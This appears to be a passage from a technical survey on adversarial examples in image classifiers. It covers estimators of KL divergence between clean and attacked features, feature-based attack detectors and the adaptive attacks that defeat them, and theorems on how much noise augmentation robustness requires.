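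KL(perturbed ‖ clean) is the relevant direction for the off-manifold hypothesis because it grows when perturbed features fall where clean features are rare. KL(clean ‖ perturbed) grows when perturbed features become rare where clean features are common. It is hard to interpret a result without knowing which direction was computed.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

#### Gaussian fits

The quickest method is to compute the mean and covariance of each set and put them into the closed-form KL divergence between two Gaussians. This misses any difference in shape that leaves the mean and covariance unchanged. For example, the two classes at +2 and −2 together have a mean of 0 and a variance of 5. If an attack replaced them with a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance, the computed divergence would be 0.

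A Gaussian fit also produces a divergence when there is none. Take two separate samples of $n$ feature vectors from the same distribution, and fit a Gaussian to each. The fits differ slightly by chance. Each has $d$ numbers for its mean and $d(d+1)/2$ for its covariance, so $k = d(d+3)/2$ in all. For small differences, KL is half the squared difference in parameters, weighted by the Fisher information $J$ (a measure of how sharply the data pin the parameters down), a relation that van Erven and Harremoës also list. Each fit has sampling error with covariance $J^{-1}/n$, and the difference between two independent fits has twice that. On average, then,

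$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(J\cdot\tfrac{2}{n}J^{-1}\right) = \frac{k}{n} = \frac{d(d+3)}{2n}.$$

With 512 features and 10,000 samples per set, this is about 13 nats from identical distributions, more than the real attack across the line produced. Almost all of it comes from the covariances; the means contribute 0.05 nats. The approximation is also too kind when $n$ isn't much larger than $d$. For truly Gaussian features one can work out the average exactly:

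| Features | Samples per set | False divergence, approximate | False divergence, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 10,000 | 13.2 nats | 13.9 nats |
| 512 | 1,000 | 132 nats | 271 nats |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.23 nats | 0.24 nats |

The second row matters in practice because CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. With 512 samples or fewer, the sample covariance has no inverse, so the formula cannot be computed.

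Reducing the number of features removes the bias but can also discard the signal. In the two-dimensional example, principal component analysis would keep the direction along the line and drop the direction across it, reducing the KL divergence from 12.5 nats to 0.

#### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimates assume no particular shape. For each attacked feature vector, let $\rho_i$ be the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other attacked vectors, and $\nu_i$ the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the clean ones. If clean neighbours are much farther away, the clean density there must be low. With $n$ attacked and $m$ clean samples, the estimate is

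$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\nu_i}{\rho_i} + \ln\frac{m}{n-1} .$$

The factor $d$ appears because density falls with the $d$-th power of neighbour distance, but it makes the estimate too large when features lie on a low-dimensional surface. If both sets lie on the same 20-dimensional surface inside a 512-dimensional space, the correct factor is 20, and using 512 multiplies the estimate by about 26. Adding 512 units that always output zero would double the estimate without adding any information.

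Aksoy and colleagues worked with class scores, where they could remove one redundant dimension by subtracting the last score from the others. They repeatedly split a dataset at random into two halves and chose the $k$ that brought the estimated divergence between the halves closest to zero. Even so, on artificial black-and-white images with a known divergence, their estimates were reliable only between about 6 and 15 pixels a side, and were too low for larger images.

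A better estimator probably wouldn't help much. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) proves that the nearest-neighbour method is nearly optimal in the worst case for the families of distributions it studies. It also notes that no estimator converges uniformly over all continuous distributions.

#### Trained discriminators

The third method trains a classifier to tell attacked features from clean ones. With equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier's log-odds equal $\ln p(z)/q(z)$, so averaging the log-odds over attacked features held out from training gives the KL divergence.

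The classifier method can fail when the two sets are far apart, because a classifier can separate them almost perfectly while its log-odds are badly wrong. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments it appeared once the true divergence passed about 20 nats. Their simplest demonstration compares two Gaussians with standard deviations of one-millionth and 1, which are 13.3 nats apart by the closed form. The classifier has a single parameter, and a grid search finds its best value, so the model and the optimiser can't be the source of the error. With 10,000 samples the estimate was still far off, and reducing the error linearly took an exponential increase in data. Rhodes and colleagues address the problem by building a chain of intermediate datasets and estimating the ratio between each neighbouring pair.

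A small estimated divergence isn't necessarily reliable. *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018) tested classifier-based estimates on Gaussians with a known divergence and found them inaccurate regardless of dimension. In 1 and 10 dimensions, training a model on the estimate still reduced the true divergence, so a classifier can be useful for training even if it measures divergence poorly.

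#### A limit on every method

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can guarantee from a modest sample that the KL divergence is large without assumptions about the distributions. If a method gives a lower bound that holds with high confidence for all distributions, the bound it computes from $N$ samples of $Q$ will almost never exceed $\ln N$. With 10,000 clean samples, that limit is about 9.2 nats.

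The proof uses a clean distribution in which one image in $N$, on average, comes from the attacked distribution. The true divergence is then at most $\ln N$, because the clean density is at least $1/N$ of the attacked density everywhere. But a sample of $N$ clean images has at least a one-in-four chance of containing none of these rare images, and it then cannot be distinguished from a sample of a distribution without them. The result holds even if the attacked distribution is known exactly. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the version for samples from both distributions. Certifying the 12.5 nats of the worked example without assumptions would take about 270,000 clean samples.

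Estimates without a guarantee can go higher, but their variance becomes large. *Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024) quotes a lower bound on the variance for a broad family of estimators, including those that train a discriminator. In large samples, the variance is at least $(e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1)/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples. At 12.5 nats and 10,000 samples, that would mean a standard deviation of at least 5 nats.

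A Gaussian fit can exceed the ceiling because it assumes a shape for the tails. An estimate of 100 nats from such a fit relies on extrapolating the clean density to regions where no clean features were observed. The estimate may be reasonable for ranking layers or attacks, but it shouldn't be taken as a measured probability.

### Other distances between distributions

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M = (P+Q)/2$, and takes the mean of the two KL values. It is symmetric and never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A discriminator trained in the usual way estimates it as $\ln 2$ minus the discriminator's average loss, and Qian and colleagues use this quantity. However, Arjovsky and Bottou show that the divergence saturates at $\ln 2$ for any two thin manifolds that don't line up, so it also doesn't distinguish a small departure from a large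 one.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel $k(x,y)$, a similarity score that is high for nearby points. It compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y) .$$

With a bounded kernel, the maximum mean discrepancy is always finite, and its sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any number of dimensions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. It grows steadily as two manifolds separate, but multiplying all the features by ten also multiplies it by ten, and it is hard to estimate from samples in high dimensions.

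The table applies all four to the shift of 0.05, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 for the MMD.

| Measure | Shift across the line | Shift along the line |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 12.5 | 0.00125 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.68 | 0.0003 |
| Squared MMD | 0.0014 | 0.0005 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The Wasserstein distance is the same for both shifts, and the MMD is only three times larger for one than for the other. Both measures stay finite on sparse data because they don't depend on how sparse the data are, but for the same reason they barely distinguish shifts that leave the manifold from shifts that stay on it. A narrower kernel would help in two dimensions, but in 512 dimensions almost all pairs of points are far apart, and a very narrow kernel gives them all a similarity of about zero. The KL divergence separates the two kinds of shift but is much harder to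 estimate. None of the four measures detects the class swap in pooled data, because the two pooled distributions are identical.

### Controls for a sound test

The first control applies the whole procedure to two sets of clean images, with the same sample sizes and settings, over many random splits. This reveals the false 13 nats of the Gaussian fit and shows how much the estimate varies by chance. The main comparison must have the same design, with one half of the images attacked and the other half left clean. If attacked images are instead compared with their own originals, as many experimenters would naturally do, the sampling errors of the two sets largely cancel in a Gaussian fit, so the baseline no longer applies. In a nearest-neighbour estimate, an attacked image's closest clean neighbour will often be its own original, which pulls the estimate down and can make it negative.

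Randomly adding or subtracting $\epsilon$ at every pixel value gives noise with the same L-infinity and L2 size as an attack that changes every value by $\epsilon$. This noise also moves images off the manifold, so if it produces a similar feature divergence but hardly any errors, the divergence can't explain the attack's errors. If the attack produces a much larger divergence than the noise, this is mostly because the encoder amplifies the attacked directions, since both kinds of image lie about equally far from the data.

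One could also ask whether attacked features look more like noisy features or more like clean ones. The difference between the two divergences is an average log-ratio over attacked features:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q_{\text{clean}}) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q_{\text{noisy}}) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\left[\ln\frac{q_{\text{noisy}}(z)}{q_{\text{clean}}(z)}\right].$$

*Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) studies quantities of this form. Even when both densities on the right are known exactly, a confidence interval that is valid for every $P$ will, with high probability, be at least as wide as the sum of the two divergences minus $2\ln N$. If each divergence is 50 nats, 10,000 attacked samples can't narrow the interval below about 82 nats. In practice, the ratio must also be learned from clean and noisy features, then applied to attacked features that were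 not in its training data. Amalanshu and colleagues found that including samples from the third distribution in training can reduce the error.

Flips, crops and colour changes alter an image's features but not its label. In *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Luo, Wang and Wang (2023) measured the MMD between altered CIFAR-10 training images and unaltered test images. PGD perturbations produced only a small gap, as did mild crops and flips, while aggressive cropping with colour changes produced a gap six times that of the mild augmentations. Most of this comparison was in pixel space, though they report similar trends for features. Part of the result may be due to the MMD being poor at detecting differences along directions in which the data vary little. A KL divergence might rank the alterations differently. The result is still a good reason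 to include harmless augmentations as a control, because it shows that a large distance between distributions doesn't imply that a perturbation is adversarial.

If on-manifold attacks raise the KL divergence between clean and perturbed features as much as ordinary attacks do, a high divergence doesn't show that an input has left the manifold. Testing this on photographs requires a learned generator to approximate the manifold. Because the generator slightly alters every image, the attacked images should be compared with unattacked images that have also passed through it.

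KL divergence can be estimated separately for each class, with attacked images grouped by either true or predicted label. Grouping them by true label shows the change of class. Grouping them by predicted label tests whether attacked images classified as cats, for example, have the features of ordinary cats. If they do, the attack has moved them to a normal part of feature space, and the divergence within the true class only reflects the change of class. If they don't, their features are unusual even for the predicted class, which is the closest this method comes to showing that an image is off the manifold in feature space.

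There is usually too little data for these per-class estimates. A CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so splitting them for a clean baseline leaves 500 in each half, too few to fit a Gaussian to 512 features. The training set has 5,000 images per class, but the network has already been fitted to them, so their features may differ from those of test images even without an attack. The experimenter usually has to project the features onto fewer directions first, choosing those directions on separate clean images and using the same ones in every control. Keeping only the high-variance directions risks discarding the signal the test is meant to find.

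## What feature comparisons have found, and whether they can detect attacks

Few published studies measure the KL divergence between clean and attacked features at each layer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) come closest in *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genome*. They attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier, on 20,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes, using a one-step gradient attack, a many-step version of it, and DeepFool. At every layer, they compared each photograph's features before and after the attack. The KL divergence was small in the early layers and grew with depth under all three attacks. They report the values only in a graph. They did not measure the effect of random noise for comparison, relying instead on another group's finding that it stays roughly constant across a network's layers.

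Their KL divergence compares one image with its attacked copy, treating each channel's share of a layer's total activation as a probability. It can be much smaller than the KL divergence between two populations of feature vectors. Suppose a layer has 512 equally active channels and an attack doubles one of them. The KL divergence between the shares is 0.0006 nats. If that channel normally varies by only 1% between images, the doubling is a shift of 100 standard deviations, and the population KL divergence would be 5,000 nats.

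The population KL divergence can't rise with depth, but the difference between a clean image's features and those of its adversarial version can. A successful attack makes some growth almost inevitable, because the two images start out nearly identical and end up with different class scores. An attack that stayed on the data manifold would also produce this growth.

### Separation in trained networks

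Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, compared whole populations of features from clean and attacked versions of 1,000 images. They took 100 feature vectors per image after each of ResNet-50's four blocks and projected them to two dimensions with t-SNE and two similar methods. In a normally trained network, the clean and attacked vectors already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. Even vectors that might come from the background of a picture overlapped little.

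They conclude that attacks create features that natural images never produce. If so, the attacked images are off the manifold in feature space, and therefore off the data manifold too. They also retrained parts of a network on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Retraining only the early layers made the network robust, while retraining only the late layers did not.

But the evidence on features consists of pictures, with no statistic and no noise control, and such pictures depend heavily on the plotting method. Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, plotted the output scores of one ResNet-50 in four ways. t-SNE and UMAP showed the classes as tight clusters, while the other two methods showed them overlapping.

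Siddiqui and Breuel found that after adversarial training, the features of clean and attacked images matched closely, including the positions of the densest regions. Attacks still succeeded on many images. The successful attacks probably give an image the ordinary features of a wrong class, so a feature comparison would miss them even if the images are off the data manifold.

A plain distance between clean and attacked features can grow even while a network is being trained to resist attacks. In *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (2025), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues studied three methods that fine-tune a normally trained network on attacked images to make it robust. The L-infinity distance between clean and attacked features in the last hidden layer rose overall during fine-tuning. They attribute the rise to features that the attack confuses, but this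 distance also rises if all the features get larger.

### Neighbourhoods and normalisation

Kotyan and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by using only the order of an image's neighbours. An image's k* value is the rank of its nearest neighbour from a different class, divided by the number of images in its own class. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, 50 per class, and the final scores of a ResNet-50. On clean images, the average k* was 0.12, so an image's sixth-nearest neighbour was typically about the first from another class. The table compares a PGD attack with harmless alterations.

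| Alteration | Mean k* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 76.15% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.05 | 0.10 | 73.20% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.26 | 0.04 | 42.44% |
| Crop to the central 140 pixels | 0.05 | 54.36% |
| Rotation by 60 degrees | 0.05 | 40.90% |
| PGD attack, 4/255 | 0.05 | 0.00% |

The attack and the rotation have the same k*, although the model classifies none of the attacked images correctly and 41% of the rotated ones. A low k* therefore doesn't show that images have been attacked or have left the manifold. With pixel values from 0 to 1, weak noise of strength 0.05 moves an image about three times as far in L2 as the attack can, yet it disturbs the neighbourhoods much less. An encoder that amplifies the attacked directions can explain this difference, but distance from the manifold can't. k* also can't show how far attacked features are from clean ones, because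 each set of altered images is compared only with itself.

Training experiments also provide evidence that clean and attacked images have different feature statistics. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020), Xie and colleagues trained classifiers on both kinds of image. They gave attacked images their own batch-normalisation layers, used only during training. Adding attacked images tended to lower accuracy on clean images when both kinds shared these layers, but with separate layers it raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large classifier, by 0.7 percentage points.

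Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that clean and attacked images come from two different distributions. The result fits that view, but it concerns only the mean and variance of each channel, which heavy cropping or a change of colour could also shift. It shows that attacked features have moved but gives very little information about where.

### Two populations or one image

A statistical test can show that two sets of images differ even when it cannot identify which set a particular image belongs to. Suppose an attack shifts one feature by half a standard deviation. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will detect 13% of attacked images when applied to them one at a time. When applied to sets of 50 attacked images, it will detect 97% of the sets, because averaging makes the shift seven times as large relative to the noise.

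A detector normally has to judge images one at a time, and most of them are clean. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 5% of clean images, only about 2% of the images it flags will be attacks.

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse and colleagues applied the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a Gaussian kernel to the images themselves, and it distinguished sets of clean images from sets of attacked ones. The test didn't identify individual attacks, so they also trained classifiers with an extra class for adversarial inputs. Later work found that the MMD test missed stronger attacks, which raised the question of whether those images came from a different distribution.

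In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Gao and colleagues found that earlier attacks had gone undetected because of flaws in the test. It used a Gaussian kernel on pixels, which measures similarity between photographs poorly, so they replaced it with a kernel built on a network's features. They tuned the new kernel to make the test as sensitive as possible, which earlier work had not done. They also allowed for attacked images that aren't independent of one another, such as several made from the same photograph. With these changes, the test detected the attacks.

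So the earlier negative result came from a flaw in the test. But the repaired test would also detect a shift along the manifold, so its success supports only the claim that the distributions differ.

### Judging single images

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the assumption that attacked images lie off the data manifold. Their detector estimates how common an image's features are among training images of the class that the network predicts. If $X_t$ is the set of those training images and $\phi$ gives the features in the last hidden layer, the estimate is, up to a constant,

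$$\hat{K}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. An image that the network calls a cat but whose features are far from those of ordinary cats gets a low value.

The density estimate is less useful for features that lie close to the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that a second measure covers these cases: how much the network's answers vary over repeated runs with dropout, which switches off random units. A logistic regression combining the two measures achieved an area under the ROC curve of 85–93% on standard datasets including MNIST and CIFAR-10. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

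The harmless images included noisy ones. The code released with the paper, *detecting adversarial samples*, matches the size of the noise to the average L2 size of the attacks, which is a better control than most later studies have. Such noise also moves images off the data manifold, so the detector must be responding to something more specific, such as features that are unusual for the predicted class. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* later tried to make the density estimate more useful by training the classifier to place normal images close to low-dimensional manifolds in its last hidden layer.

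Ma and colleagues replaced density with local intrinsic dimension in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018). If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances from a feature vector to its $k$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1} .$$

The estimate is high when the neighbours are all about equally far away. Suppose many neighbours are spread evenly along a line, up to a distance of 1 in each direction from its middle. A point at the middle gets an estimate of 1, which is the correct dimension. A point at a height of 1 above the middle gets 4.7, because even its nearest neighbours are now at a distance of 1. So the estimate does respond when a point leaves a manifold, here the one formed by clean features. Ma and colleagues found higher values for attacked images and trained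 a detector on the values from every layer, again counting noisy images as harmless. But a natural image in a sparse part of feature space can also get a high estimate, because its neighbours can also be about equally far away.

*NIC* (2019) points out that small changes to the activation values in one layer can substantially change which units switch on in the next. Any comparison that uses a single layer can miss this, because the features in the earlier layer may look normal.

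*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) describes a detector that uses the KL divergence directly. The detector runs each image through two copies of a classifier, one of them retrained on compressed images. For each copy, it uses KL divergences between averaged feature vectors to profile how well the image's features match each class. It flags the image if the two profiles differ by more than a threshold. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it flagged between 97.8% and 100% of 10,000 attacked images for each of seven attacks.

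Those figures overstate the detector's performance. The threshold was chosen so that no clean image would exceed it, which guaranteed a false-alarm rate of zero on those images. The detector also flagged every image altered by the one-step gradient attack, although the classifier still got 62.72% of them right, so it was responding to the perturbation whether or not the classifier made a mistake. Like the measure of Chen and colleagues, the detector's KL divergence compares vectors rescaled to sum to one, so it has no direct connection to the density of natural features. None of the seven attacks was designed to evade the detector.

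### Attackers who know about the detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten early detectors, including those of Feinman et al. and Grosse et al. Attacks designed with the detector in mind defeated all ten, though dropout uncertainty was the hardest to defeat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which broke PixelDefend's likelihood-based defence, also defeated the detector based on local intrinsic dimension.

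These results also weaken the detectors as evidence about adversarial examples in general. If an attacker can fool a classifier and still produce features of normal density, then unusual features were a property of the attacks researchers had tried, not a requirement for adversarial examples. The images may well still be off the data manifold.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, argue that an attack should count as successful only if it both changes the classifier's answer and escapes detection. Reporting the two rates separately can mislead, because the images that fool the classifier may not be the ones that escape detection. They train a network to express high uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, and they report that attacks built to evade this detector were hard to construct. They suggest a second collection of photographs as one source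 of unfamiliar inputs. Those are natural images too, so the network learns more from them about other parts of the manifold than about the directions that lead off it.

No such detector can avoid missing on-manifold adversarial examples, which have nothing unnatural about them to detect.

#### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr gave a more general reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022). Suppose a detector accepts every clean image and rejects every misclassified image within a distance $\epsilon$ of a clean one. It can then be used to correctly classify any clean image that has been altered by at most $\epsilon/2$. The method is to search all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image for one that the detector accepts, and use the classifier's label for that one. Such an image always exists, because the original clean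 image is within range. Any image the search finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong.

A robust detector yields a robust classifier at half the budget, with no extra training data. The argument assumes that the classifier labels clean images correctly; any errors it makes on them carry over. The search would take far too long to run, so the argument doesn't prove that practical detection is impossible. It is mainly useful for checking published claims. Tramèr applied it to a series of detectors and found that most of their claimed results implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

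The same check applies to Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas's detector. They tested it against a one-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.02. If their detection rates held for every perturbation of that size, the construction would turn normally trained networks into a CIFAR-10 classifier with over 80% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Such networks usually lose most of their accuracy at that budget. It's much more likely that an attack designed against the detector would succeed.

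### The drift of attacked CLIP features

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, did test their method against attackers who knew about it. It works on CLIP, and compares an image's feature vector $f_x$ with those of five altered copies: a mirror flip and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees each way. The differences $d_i = f_x - f_{x_i}$ are the drift vectors, and $\bar{d}$ is their average. The consistency of the drift is

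$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d_i, \bar{d}) .$$

If $\tau$ is above 0.85, the method treats the image as attacked and shifts its features along the average drift before classifying it. The printed formula shifts them away from the altered copies. The sign is probably a misprint, because altering an image is meant to weaken the attack, so the features should move toward the copies.

The drift vectors all start from the same image, so they agree to some extent even for a clean image. Suppose the altered copies' features are scattered in random, nearly perpendicular directions around a centre. If the image is as far from that centre as its copies are, $\tau$ is about 0.77. It passes 0.85 when the image is 1.37 times as far away. A high $\tau$ therefore means that the image is an outlier among its altered copies. This geometry fits Su and Balogh's finding that thresholds of 0.7 or less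 ruin accuracy on clean images.

Consistency separated clean from attacked images almost perfectly against ordinary PGD attacks at 4/255. Across 13 datasets, average accuracy under attack rose from 0.11% to 80.94%. That is higher than CLIP's 62.57% on clean images, which is a reason for caution because an attack shouldn't make images easier to classify.

Su and Balogh attribute this to the attack's use of the true label. PGD pushes the features directly away from the correct class, so undoing the push reveals that class. They tested the idea on six datasets. Accuracy with the correction was 81% under the ordinary attack, 54% when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, and 35% when it aimed for a particular wrong class. A shared push may also explain an odd result in the work of Kotyan and colleagues, where attacked images of cars clustered more tightly as the attack grew stronger.

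Two adaptive attacks did much more damage. On another set of six datasets, one cut accuracy from about 80% to about 8%, and the other cut it to about 25%. CLIP averaged about 60% on the clean images. Both attacks used only ten steps, so a longer search might lower accuracy further. These results are still better than those of an earlier correction method for CLIP, which kept 1% to 3% accuracy against attacks adapted to it, but the near-perfect separation evidently depends on attackers ignoring the detector.

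The drift is also weak evidence about the manifold. Flipping or rotating an attacked image also flips or rotates the perturbation, so the copy is about as far from the natural images as before (rotation blurs the perturbation slightly, but a flip doesn't). Yet the attack loses much of its effect. In a test on five datasets, accuracy under attack was 77% with the standard set, but only 3% when colour changes replaced the flips and rotations. This suggests that the attacks depend on the exact position of the perturbed pixels.

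Even that dependence may not be general, because most ordinary attacks in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Crawford and colleagues survived such alterations. Their classifier had been trained on the same alterations, and their attack budget of 16/255 was four times as large as the one used on CLIP. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

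## How much augmentation would be needed in high dimensions

A detector tries to catch the images that trigger a classifier's errors without correcting them, while data augmentation tries to train the errors away. If a network fails off the data manifold because it never trained there, the obvious remedy is to train it there, on images with random noise added. But there are many directions to cover, and theorems from 2018 and 2019 that quantify the problem imply that random noise guarantees very little in thousands of dimensions. These theorems are easy to over-read, because a network's behavior between and beyond its training points matters at least as much as where those points lie.

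### Why noise misses the harmful direction

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat, and the shortest way across it is a step in direction $a$. Noise crosses the boundary only if its component along $a$ is at least as long as that step. Random noise of length $r$ in $d$ dimensions has no preferred direction, so its component along $a$ is typically about $r/\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$, that is under 2% of $r$.

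Much larger components practically never occur. In three dimensions, a quarter of all random directions lie within 60 degrees of a given direction, which gives a component of at least $r/2$. In 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one in $10^{166}$ do. An attacker who follows the gradient moves directly along $a$.

Crops, flips and colour changes miss adversarial examples for a different reason. They mostly turn one natural image into another, so they move it along the manifold. They also have only a few settings, such as an angle or a brightness, so the images they can make from one photograph form a surface of a few dimensions. The theorems below concern noise rather than these transformations.

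### The margin that noise guarantees

Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) asked in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* how robust a classifier must be if it correctly classifies noisy copies of its training images. In their main setting, a flat boundary can separate the two classes. A boundary's margin is its distance from the nearest clean training image, and $\gamma^*$ is the largest possible margin. The learner may return any flat boundary that correctly classifies every clean and noisy training point, so the guaranteed margin is the smallest margin among these boundaries.

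With no noisy copies the guaranteed margin is zero, because the boundary may touch a training image. Ruling that out takes at least $d+1$ extra points. If there are $N$ noisy copies in total, each at distance $r$ from its original in a random direction, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{guaranteed margin} \;\leq\; r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{d}} .$$

The proof slides the best boundary towards one of the classes. The boundary stays correct until it meets a noisy copy. No noisy copy is far from its clean image in that direction, so the boundary can move almost up to the clean images.

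For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and $\delta = 0.01$, one noisy copy per image limits the guaranteed margin to 10% of $r$. Ten thousand copies per image, or 500 million in all, raise the limit only to 13%. Reaching half of $r$ would take about $10^{165}$ copies.

But the formula limits the margin only as a share of $r$, and the trainer can increase $r$. Rajput and colleagues also prove that with longer noise, a polynomial number of copies is enough. For 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 images, one can use noise about seven times as long as $\gamma^*$ and make $d^2$, or 9.4 million, copies of each image. With probability above 99%, every boundary that separates the augmented data then has a margin of at least $\gamma^*/8$. (These figures allow for a factor of two lost in the printed proof.) The total is 470 billion noisy images, which is a lot but far fewer than $10^{165}$.

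Longer noise works because the noisy copies surround the image. If all the copies lie on one side of a flat boundary, so does their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. With enough copies, the hull includes a ball around the clean image, so noise can protect the region close to the image even if no copy lands there. The noise training of Kindermans and Staats is consistent with this, since their noise was about 32 times as long as the attack it protected against.

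The noise can't grow indefinitely, because once $r$ reaches $\sqrt{d}\,\gamma^*$, about 55 times the best margin, roughly one noisy copy in six lands on the wrong side of the best boundary. For two training images, Rajput and colleagues prove that at some fixed multiple of this length, almost certainly no flat boundary can separate the noisy classes.

Some of this carries over to curved boundaries if the classifier is "respectful", meaning that whenever training points with the same label lie close together, it gives that label to their whole convex hull. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training point, are respectful at small scales. Noise gives respectful classifiers a similar guarantee, and in the two-image case that guarantee can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Neural networks aren't known to be respectful, although Rajput and colleagues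 cite evidence that they often assign the same label along the straight line between two images of one class.

### Balls around the data, and the tube around the manifold

The margin theorems guarantee robustness only around the training images. An attacker can start from any natural image, so a robust classifier has to be correct throughout the tube of points within the budget $\epsilon$ of the manifold. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) idealise adversarial training by assuming that the classifier is correct throughout a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around every training image. They then calculate how much of the tube these balls fill. Training with random noise achieves far less than they assume, so their argument applies even more strongly to augmentation.

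In their simplest case the manifold is a flat patch with $k$ dimensions, and the training images form a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the patch. For even $k$, the share of the tube inside the balls is then at most

$$\frac{(\pi k/4)^{k/2}}{(h+1)(h+2)\cdots(h+k/2)},$$

where $h$ is half the codimension. With $k=20$ and $d=3{,}072$, the denominator is $1527 \times 1528 \times \cdots \times 1536$, or about $10^{32}$. The numerator is about $10^{12}$, so the balls fill at most about $10^{-20}$ of the tube, even though they cover the patch completely. Nor is the grid a small one. A patch ten times as wide as $\epsilon$ needs about $10^{27}$ training images.

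The share is so small because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume is near its outer surface. A random point in this tube is typically more than 99.9% of the way to the surface. At that height, a ball around a training image covers only a column above its centre with a radius of about 2.6% of $\epsilon$, while the grid points are 45% of $\epsilon$ apart.

This also makes the result less alarming than it sounds, because covering a slightly narrower tube doesn't get harder as the codimension grows. If the grid is twice as fine, so that every point of the patch is within $\epsilon/2$ of a training image, then by Pythagoras the balls contain the entire tube of radius $0.87\epsilon$, however many dimensions the surrounding space has. On a 20-dimensional patch, a grid twice as fine takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as many images. So the number of images needed depends mainly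 on the dimension of the manifold, and the codimension matters only for the outermost layer of the tube. CIFAR-10's 5,000 images per class are far too few for either grid.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare the ball-based learner with a nearest-neighbour classifier on two parallel flat sheets. To classify every point in the same tube correctly, the ball-based learner needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many training points. For $k=20$ the factor is between about a thousand and a million, depending on the budget. The nearest-neighbour classifier does better because it extends each label straight outwards from the manifold. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the ball-based learner may give any answer outside the balls.

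#### Networks outside the balls

An experiment in a follow-up paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), lets us check the assumption. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed two-dimensional sheets 2 apart and adversarially trained small networks with an L2 budget of 1. They put the test points at the centres of the grid squares, exactly 1 away from the nearest training points. Any step perpendicular to the sheet therefore takes a test point outside every ball, where the theory's guarantee does not apply.

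The networks did well there anyway. Their accuracy under attack, averaged over budgets, was 94% with a codimension of 10 and 87% with a codimension of 500. By the formula above, the balls cover at most 26% of the tube in the first case and at most 0.6% in the second. Robustness did fall as the codimension rose, as the theory predicts, but accuracy fell by only seven percentage points while the bound on coverage fell by a factor of about 40. Networks evidently extend labels outwards too, though less reliably than nearest neighbours.

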